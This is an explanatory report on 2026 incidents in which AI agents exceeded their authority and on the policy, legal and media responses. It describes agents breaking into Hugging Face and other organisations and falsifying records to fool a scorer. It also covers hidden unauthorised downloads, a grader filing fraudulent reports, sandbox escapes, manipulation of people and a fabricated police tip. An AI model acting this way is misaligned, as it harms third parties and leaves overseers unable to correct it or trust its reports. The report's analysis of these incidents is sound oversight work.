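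Within hours, agents had found a general way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But some had read the published paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got their answers. Much of their work over the next few days went into deceiving or tampering with the scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got their answers, and they could have submitted the ones they already had.

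Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few declined, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." after noting that other agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

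At least a fifth of the agents whose records the researchers read showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% did so in small trials. Their stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But falsified records could still mislead human investigators, who rely on the same records.

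#### How independent was the investigation?

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The records were too long for them to read, so they relied on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

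A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigation blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US government investigators have after a plane crash. Wijk and colleagues say that when they drafted the report, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. They stand by their conclusions, and the main ones are unflattering enough to OpenAI that heavy censorship seems unlikely. The investigation is weaker because of what they were not allowed to examine. METR had already asked AI companies to log such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

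### Tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's announcement led other developers to disclose their own cases. On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April, and it added a fourth case in September. Google and Meta acknowledged similar incidents. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, all three companies blamed test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. Meta named Irregular as the outside firm that had made the error.

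| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's system and read a user's personal information, after trying and failing to abort |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Internal Anthropic research model | Compromised unrelated accounts, then backed off |
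| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that real systems installed |
| A Gemini model from Google | Breached the systems of three companies in May 2026 |
| A Meta model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | Breached another company and changed its internal systems |

These cases resemble the Replit deletion more than the Hugging Face incident. The testers had asked the models to attack something, and the target was real because of the testers' mistake. Opus 4.7 seems to have attacked the wrong company by accident. The connection error explains how a model could reach a stranger's computer, but not why some of the models kept going. The internal model backed off, which suggests that a model can sometimes notice that something is wrong.

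In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, during tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried to manipulate people to get results. Hindustan Times reports 19 recorded actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Those totals are weak evidence of which model is safer unless the institute ran both equally often under the same conditions. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists a case from July in which an Anthropic model made up an anonymous tip about a homicide and sent it to the Philadelphia police.

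The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group that tracks reports of such behaviour, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. Journalists and companies had just started looking for incidents, so the rise may reflect more reporting as well as more misbehaviour.

### What OpenAI found when it looked back

After July, OpenAI began searching its records for other cases. The review covers around 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). By early October, the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. It has not said that every case involved a successful break-in, and it described the Hugging Face case as the most severe it had found.

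The biggest political row followed a case in Australia, where an OpenAI research agent got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Developpez's *Le président sud-coréen estime que des modèles d'IA ont été utilisés* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that rogue AI agents had hacked the health department's website. The agent's action was unsanctioned, but its seriousness is disputed. A statistics portal is different from a store of patients' files, yet a later lawsuit by California accuses OpenAI's agents of reaching "government databases storing sensitive health information", a claim no court has tested.

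In late September OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered a website of the US Department of Education and interacted improperly with sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked its own records. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that the foundation found OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits and tried unsuccessfully to break into a public note-taking tool. The edits were tests that readers never saw. The agents had also sent Wikimedia's systems millions of requests, which may have contributed to an outage in May.

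On 16 September OpenAI adopted a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and published six cases with it, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. By October its page listed 19. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes four that had happened in June, three of which OpenAI discovered only in August or September:

- An agent found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task. Its reasoning raised the question of permission, then suggested that the money was probably abandoned or would be stolen anyway.
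- An agent that was supposed to look up public information entered an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. It did not mention this in its answer.
- An agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government site that had at first refused its request. Its reasoning questioned the ethics several times, but it carried on.
- An agent connected to the internet although its reasoning showed that it knew this was forbidden. It kept working on the method after it had finished the task.

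Another model graded the hospital task and didn't consistently flag the unauthorised download. On 6 October a grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation's results. On 18 November OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The company suspects the cause was training meant to help models resist hidden instructions.

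### Does "rogue" fit?

The word appeared in headlines within two days of OpenAI's announcement, and politicians soon used it too. It can mean that a system disobeyed its instructions, or that it has turned against the people who made it and is pursuing its own aims. The evidence for disobedience is good in OpenAI's cases but much weaker in the misconfigured tests, where the models were mostly following instructions in the wrong place.

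There is little evidence that any of these systems had turned against people. At Hugging Face, the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI did find that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group, which is the closest any came to an independent purpose. This resembles Omohundro's subgoals, although the group's final goal was still to cheat on the test.

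Stuart Russell prefers the term "loss of control". He told a conference in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". He is right that the company could not direct or correct the agents for several days, because it didn't know what they were doing. Once it knew, it began stopping the test runs. The episode was a serious failure of oversight, but not a case in which nobody had a clear way to regain control.

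### Careless testing or a real hazard?

Many of the details suggest that OpenAI was careless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI had not applied the protections that its customers' agents have, and it was not running the system that monitors agents' reasoning during these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. When OpenAI later tested the model with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, its tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

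California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made this argument in court on 16 November, when he sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition. He called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth above safety. His office counts at least 80 incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. This reply is a weak defence of OpenAI's own testing, but it supports the claim that the hazard is real.

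Not every official accusation has been accurate. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers about a model that OpenAI had "released" in July, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But the model behind most of the attack was a research one that OpenAI never intended to release publicly.

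People who see a real hazard point to what the agents did once carelessness gave them an opportunity. OpenAI had not asked any agent to take it, but hundreds did, although they often acknowledged in their reasoning that they shouldn't. OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to training. During one training run, the model tried more and more often to probe the systems around it, and the training then reinforced this. Financiarul quotes Bengio, who suggests a simple mechanism. If the program that scores an answer doesn't detect cheating, it rewards the cheating, and the model becomes more likely to cheat next time.

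The hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring than it seems. If 700 agents joined an attack without the usual protections, a rate 100 times lower would still give seven, and in July a single agent's post was enough to start the message board. OpenAI measured the reduction afterwards, on a test where it already knew what to look for. It also used hindsight to improve its monitoring, so the claim that the system would have caught the attack in time is probably overstated.

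In September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, another research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then set teams of agents to try to escape from its improved test environments, and they got out through previously unknown flaws. Careless testing is probably the best explanation for why these particular companies became victims, but containment must also be difficult if a developer that is trying hard to contain its agents keeps finding new ways out.

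The remedy depends on the explanation. If the cause was carelessness, OpenAI needs stronger isolation, working monitors and staff who act on warnings. Developers may also have to change how they train models, or train them more slowly, if the models themselves are the hazard. OpenAI's response includes all of these measures.

### Two pauses and a shelved model

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, when OpenAI published its account of the attack.

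In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models. It had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause, after the September escape, was broader than the first. The company stopped training its most capable models and using them internally with tools. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned this only on 23 October. OpenAI said that it had fixed the flaws its own agents had found, restricted internet access, and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It also said that it had found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet without the monitors noticing.

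The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood published the results of a separate pilot review. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected the protections on its products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

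The pauses of two weeks and 11 days matter because OpenAI stopped work on its own most valuable products over something its models had done. They were short compared with the 2023 open letter's demand that every laboratory stop for six months, but the company described the cost and the delay to its research as significant. Outsiders cannot judge whether the danger was lower on 1 October than on 20 September, because they have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account.

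In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at the company, said the model had not quite met the standard for staying within what a user had authorised, or for telling the user what work it had done. The agents in the June cases failed these two requirements most clearly. By November there were doubts about the release of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, although OpenAI has not linked any delay to the incidents, according to Inc. Russia.

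In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models while they train, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. This answers some of the criticism of the July inquiry, but Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material.

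### Who changed their mind

People who had long feared a loss of control saw the Hugging Face attack as confirmation. Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called it "a warning shot to not make them smarter" (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). More surprisingly, OpenAI used the same phrase a month later and wrote that its models were approaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control". In 2016 the White House had said that such concerns should have little impact on policy. Ten years later, a leading developer was raising them about its own products, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down.

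Jacob Coxon, who worked at Anthropic on the first and largest stage of training models, resigned in early September and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the blackmail study and still works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade.

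Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, which he gave without a calculation. His stated reason, that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, was already true before July. The figure is therefore better evidence of what some safety researchers already believed than of what they learned from the incidents. But he was a senior employee speaking publicly about his own industry, and readers who had just seen the news from Hugging Face were more likely to take him seriously.

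The same caution applies to Bill Gates, who wrote on 30 September that "the world isn't awake to the dangers of this technology". He had said in 2015 that he was worried about superintelligence, so he was restating an old concern more urgently.

Others were unmoved, including Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford. He does not doubt AI's abilities, and has argued that it may already have reached something like general intelligence. But in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risk that aliens might land tomorrow, and blamed films for the fear. He is right that breaking into a company is a long way from ending humanity, and nothing in the incidents shows how an agent would go from one to the other. The comparison with aliens works less well against the more modest claim that agents will damage other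 people's systems without being told to, because they have already done that.

By the autumn, officials were also raising AI as a possible cause of other incidents. In October South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said there were signs that someone had used AI to hack several banks, one of which had lost the details of about 25,000 customers. If so, a person misused the AI, and the police are still investigating. In November, computer failures hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence, and said he was 98% certain the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators traced the regulator's problem to the installation of a router, while JPMorgan blamed a software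 bug and Microsoft a shortage of network capacity.

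## How did official reports, company rules and laws change their account of the risk?

Governments had a written account of the risk from agents more than two years before the attack on Hugging Face. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the countries present agreed to support a scientific review of the dangers of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), came out in May 2024. It linked loss of control to advanced AI agents but recorded broad agreement that existing systems were too limited to pose a significant risk of it.

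Two full editions followed, in January 2025 and February 2026. Many of the same people worked on both editions, which cover largely the same subjects, so the differences between them are fairly good evidence of how expert opinion changed.

### Two editions of one report

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) has ten pages on loss of control and nine on the labour market. The 2026 edition (Bengio and colleagues) has eight and five. Because the later edition is shorter, shares are a better guide than page counts. Loss of control grew from about 10% of the chapter on risks to 15%, while the labour market stayed just under 10%. But the rest of the chapter also changed. Counting only the risks that both editions discuss there, loss of control fell from 20% to 18% and the labour market from 18% to 11%. On either count, coverage of the labour market shrank relative to coverage of loss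 of control, though the difference was only a few pages.

The 2026 edition attributes its main change to scope. It narrows its focus to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops the earlier sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It keeps the section on the labour market, so jobs were evidently still a concern. However, its list of seven key developments since the first edition has no entry on employment or wages. The closest entry is on how fast people have adopted AI.

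The 2026 edition discusses jobs more calmly and with more data than the 2025 edition. In 2025 Bengio wrote that the effects "would likely be profound" if AI came to outperform people on many complex tasks, and cited the right to work in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one reason to study them. A year later, Bengio and colleagues could draw on studies from the United States and Denmark that found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. Both editions include an estimate that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, and describe economists as divided about what comes next.

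Agents appear in the sections on loss of control and the labour market, and the 2025 edition opens both sections with the same definition of an AI agent. Neither edition presents agents and jobs as competing subjects.

The account of unreliable AI changed more. In the 2025 edition, the typical failure was a bad answer, such as false medical or legal advice that a user then followed. The 2026 edition adds failures by agents, such as an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool.

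In 2025 Bengio wrote that the risk of losing control of AI depended mainly on whether future systems would be able to undermine human control, and whether they would use that ability. Bengio and colleagues added a third factor, where the system is used, which includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent in a shop's refund system and an agent in an electricity grid might run on the same model, but the second could do far more damage. This addition matters for policy because an operator can change an agent's permissions without first solving the problem of what the model is trying to do.

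The evidence about deception also changed. The 2025 edition described a model that behaved well only while someone was watching as "at least a theoretical possibility". The 2026 edition reported that leading models regularly recognised when they were being tested, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual when researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions. Both editions nevertheless conclude that current systems cannot cause loss of control, and that experts disagree widely about future ones.

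Part of that reassurance is now out of date. The 2026 edition, which covers research published before December 2025, described sustained autonomous operation as "not yet feasible". It also reported that models that tried to undermine oversight in the laboratory usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Five months after publication, hundreds of agents worked together against Hugging Face for days before OpenAI understood what was happening. That episode still falls well short of the report's definition of loss of control.

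### OpenAI's thresholds

In their own risk documents, developers state in advance which model abilities would call for stronger precautions. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such a document in 2025.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Lost wages could reach that sum if, for example, four million people each lost $50,000 a year, a total of $200 billion a year. But OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy. Unemployment that builds up over several years, and that a government can cushion, would probably not meet that criterion. The framework therefore leaves out most employment effects, whether or not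 OpenAI intended this.

Three categories pass the tests: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which is the use of AI to speed up AI research. Self-improvement has two thresholds:

- High: the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024.
- Critical: the model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

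An earlier version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked "model autonomy". In April 2025 the company split that category up. It kept tracking self-improvement but moved long-range autonomy and self-replication down to a tier for further research, because it thought the accounts of how they would cause severe harm were still immature. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long enough sequence of actions without human direction to complete something like a major cyberattack. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could accept the demotion of nuclear risks but strongly disliked the demotion of long-range autonomy.

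Events have since supported his objection, although OpenAI had not overlooked the danger. The framework's entry on cyberattacks warns that a model with long-range autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. This warning reasonably describes what went wrong at OpenAI fifteen months later. The framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches the High threshold for cyberattacks.

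OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave two reasons for more urgent work on monitoring, alignment and containment: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, with restrictions on its strongest cyber abilities. The company itself judges whether its safeguards are good enough. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

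OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, gives control a more prominent place. It has risk tiers for loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These match the four risks in the European Union's code of practice for the most powerful models, so legal requirements may explain the change at least as well as any change of mind about agents.

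### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 and issued five versions between February and July 2026. The July version has four thresholds, two on chemical and biological weapons and two directly relevant to agents.

Anthropic calls one of these thresholds "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system crosses it when people rely on it heavily, when it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and when it has at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects systems to cross this threshold first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence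 about their safety. Much like the third condition in the 2026 safety report, the threshold depends on where people use the system as well as what it can do.

A model crosses the other threshold, for automated research, if it could replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Although this test resembles a question about jobs, the harm Anthropic has in mind is that AI progress would become too fast to manage, not that employees would lose their salaries.

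A model can also cross the threshold by helping to double the rate of AI progress, even if the company keeps all its researchers. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because other things, such as the supply of chips, also limit progress.

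OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a fivefold speed-up in progress, so Anthropic's would probably be reached earlier. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measures against its own progress in 2024, while Anthropic measures against both the trend it would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained progress it has seen.

Neither policy is a law, and Anthropic's promises have weakened in one important respect. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer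 stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence.

The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company does little about its rivals' models. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes has not yet arisen, and a promise that lapses whenever competitors are reckless protects people least when they most need it. The policy does include commitments that apply if competitors make the same ones. In August Anthropic paused some of its riskier training anyway, which suggests that a company's response to a scare may not depend much on what its policy requires.

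### What developers disclose, and who an agent works for

These policies deal mostly with models, but customers buy agents, which also have tools, permissions and a harness. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents under six headings: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. It found that most developers share little information about safety testing or effects on society. A business choosing an agent can therefore learn more about what the product can do than about how it fails. None of the six headings covers employment, although businesses often buy agents to replace labour.

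In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* to work on some of the technical gaps. It includes voluntary guidelines to help industry write standards, open protocols that let agents from different companies work together, and research on security and identity. Identity matters when, for example, an agent asks a supplier for a shop's order history. The supplier needs a way to check that the agent represents the shop and has its permission to make such requests. Without a way to verify identity, investigators may also struggle to trace a harmful agent to its owner, as Hugging Face did in July.

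NIST presents this work as a way to encourage businesses to adopt agents with confidence and to secure American dominance in the technology. Better identity checks would make legitimate agents easier to trust and misuse easier to trace, but they would help less when an agent uses valid credentials for something its owner never wanted.

### September 2026

Three documents or agreements from September deal with control, and none of them creates a duty that a court could enforce.

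Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that. The rest of the plan depends on agreement between rivals, and that dependence had already caused problems for Anthropic's own policy. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

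On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China, and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could help if an agent from one country attacked systems in the other and neither government knew whether a person had ordered the attack. At most, it obliges the two governments to talk, and neither has agreed to limit what its companies build.

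Four days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to Associated Press and Forbes reports from the signing. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and a company that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment. The accord was a change of tone for Trump, who earlier in the month had dismissed AI guardrails and said the only one needed was a strong and smart president. Any further effect depends on what the auditors can see and publish.

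### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and binds companies. If a developer of the largest models has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. All developers of the largest models, whatever their revenue, must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

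California's SB 53 turns company frameworks from a voluntary practice into a legal requirement. GovAI notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A company still chooses much of what its framework contains but can no longer freely ignore the framework, and this may encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance document, so its better-known policy can remain voluntary.

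The law's definition of catastrophic risk comes close to describing a dangerous agent. It includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and one that, without meaningful human oversight, commits a cyberattack or acts that would count as theft or extortion if a person did them. But the harm must involve more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

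The reporting rule is also narrow. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody. The second provision might apply, because the agents tried to falsify records and OpenAI had not designed its test to provoke deception, but this is open to dispute. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on much older areas of law.

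New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting incidents. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

### An older law meets agents

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the EU adopted it in 2024, when agents were still mostly demonstrations, but parts of it fit them well. Its definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy" and outputs that affect physical or virtual surroundings, so it almost certainly covers agents. Companies that offer the most powerful general models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, or face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it must assess the risk of loss of control.

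Other parts of the Act fit agents badly. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which it mostly identifies by their intended purpose. That works for a program that sorts job applications. But if a user asks a general agent to answer complaints and then to sort applications, it is unclear who has taken on the duties of a high-risk provider. The Act also requires that people be able to oversee and stop a high-risk system, which is harder when an agent takes a thousand steps before anyone looks.

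The law largely exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The exemption was a sensible way to protect laboratories when an AI system in development could harm hardly anyone outside them. It looks harder to justify after the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. The code of practice partly fills the gap, since its signatories are expected to assess risks during development too.

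In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. That gives regulators time to work out how the rules apply to agents, but many businesses will have chosen their agents by then.

Bengio and colleagues apply the term "systemic risk" to lost jobs but not to loss of control. European law uses it differently. The four systemic risks specified in the EU's code include loss of control but not lost jobs.

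### The two frames compared

Taken together, these documents treat jobs and agents as different kinds of problem:

| | Jobs | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Lost work, lower pay, and fewer openings for people starting out | Stolen or deleted data, unauthorised payments, disrupted services and, at worst, loss of control |
| Cause | A system works well enough that an employer needs fewer people | A system does something its operator did not want, and has the access to make it count |
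| Who is affected | Workers in exposed occupations and those who depend on them | Anyone whose systems the agent can reach, including people who have never used it |
| Who answers for it | Employers and governments | The developer and the business that deploys the agent |
| Remedy | Retraining and income support | Testing, narrower permissions, monitoring, incident reporting and slower development |

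The last row explains much of why the documents differ. A developer can test a model or cut off its internet access, but it can't run an unemployment insurance scheme, so company policies naturally concentrate on the agents column. This focus also suits developers, because their products often affect employment when they sell well. The difference in focus is little evidence of which problem is larger.

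Slower AI development could address concerns about both jobs and control of AI. In 2025 Bengio pointed out that it would give workers and governments more time to adapt. The calls for a slower pace in September 2026 came mainly from people worried about control, but a bookkeeper who wanted time to retrain would also have had reason to support them.

Several laws about work break the pattern more thoroughly. California's ban on AI-only firing decisions protects people's jobs, but the danger it addresses is a machine acting without a person's approval. It requires a person to be involved in the decision, much as safety researchers recommend for an agent with access to payments. The ban does not stop a manager from considering the matter carefully and then replacing a worker with software. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on the subject in October 2025, saying it was too broad.

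An Illinois law in force since January 2026 makes employers liable if their use of AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal discriminates against protected groups, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for such decisions. The EU AI Act classifies many systems for recruiting, monitoring and dismissing workers as high-risk. Both laws address the fair treatment of workers, a concern from the 2010s debate about biased software. They would allow an employer to automate every job as long as it did so without discrimination.

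Since 2025, New York has required employers who file the state's mandatory notice of a mass layoff to indicate whether automation, including AI, was a reason. This is a form of incident reporting, a method also used for AI agents, applied to job losses. One obvious weakness is that employers, like AI developers reporting on their own agents, have reasons to prefer one answer.

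## Has attention moved from jobs to agents in the news, among the public and among experts?

Company policies and government agreements in 2026 gave a good deal of space to control, but they don't show what newspapers printed or what people worried about. Article counts can show whether agents got more coverage or a larger share of it, and polls can show whether people now rank agents above jobs as a concern.

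The evidence has a different gap for each group. Researchers have sorted tens of thousands of news articles by type of risk, but their data end in 2024. Pollsters ran many polls in September 2026, but they rarely asked people whether they worried more about losing jobs or losing control of AI. Experts have had to choose between risks in surveys, but the main surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face.

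### News coverage up to 2024

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, measured how often news outlets in six countries reported different kinds of risk from AI. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected links to 178,172 online articles in English that mentioned any of 40 AI keywords and came out between January 2022 and October 2024.
2. They managed to download 31,252 of these. The others had disappeared or were behind paywalls.
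3. GPT-4o picked out the articles that described effects of AI and wrote a one-sentence summary of each harmful effect. This produced 36,793 summaries from 12,385 articles.
4. GPT-4o then put each summary into one of seven categories, which the researchers took from a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT.

The researchers checked GPT-4o against 300 summaries they labelled by hand. It scored 0.90 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is a perfect match.

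Harm to the economy, society and the environment was the most common category overall. But it came first in only two of the six countries, and deliberate misuse of AI came first in the other four.

| Country | Articles on socioeconomic and environmental risks | Articles on malicious actors and misuse |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% |
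| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% |

Loss of control falls under a category for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. That category appeared in 21.4% of articles in Israel, 20.0% in the United States and a smaller share elsewhere. An article can describe several harms, so each country's shares add up to more than 100%, and the five largest American categories alone total 128%. The share for one risk can therefore rise without lowering the share for any other.

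These categories are too broad to compare coverage of jobs with coverage of agents. The socioeconomic and environmental category includes articles about data centres' electricity use as well as articles about layoffs. The safety category is just as mixed. Right-leaning American outlets writing about safety concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote more about how easily people could break ChatGPT's guardrails. The sample also leaves out much of the paywalled press, which includes some of the papers that politicians read.

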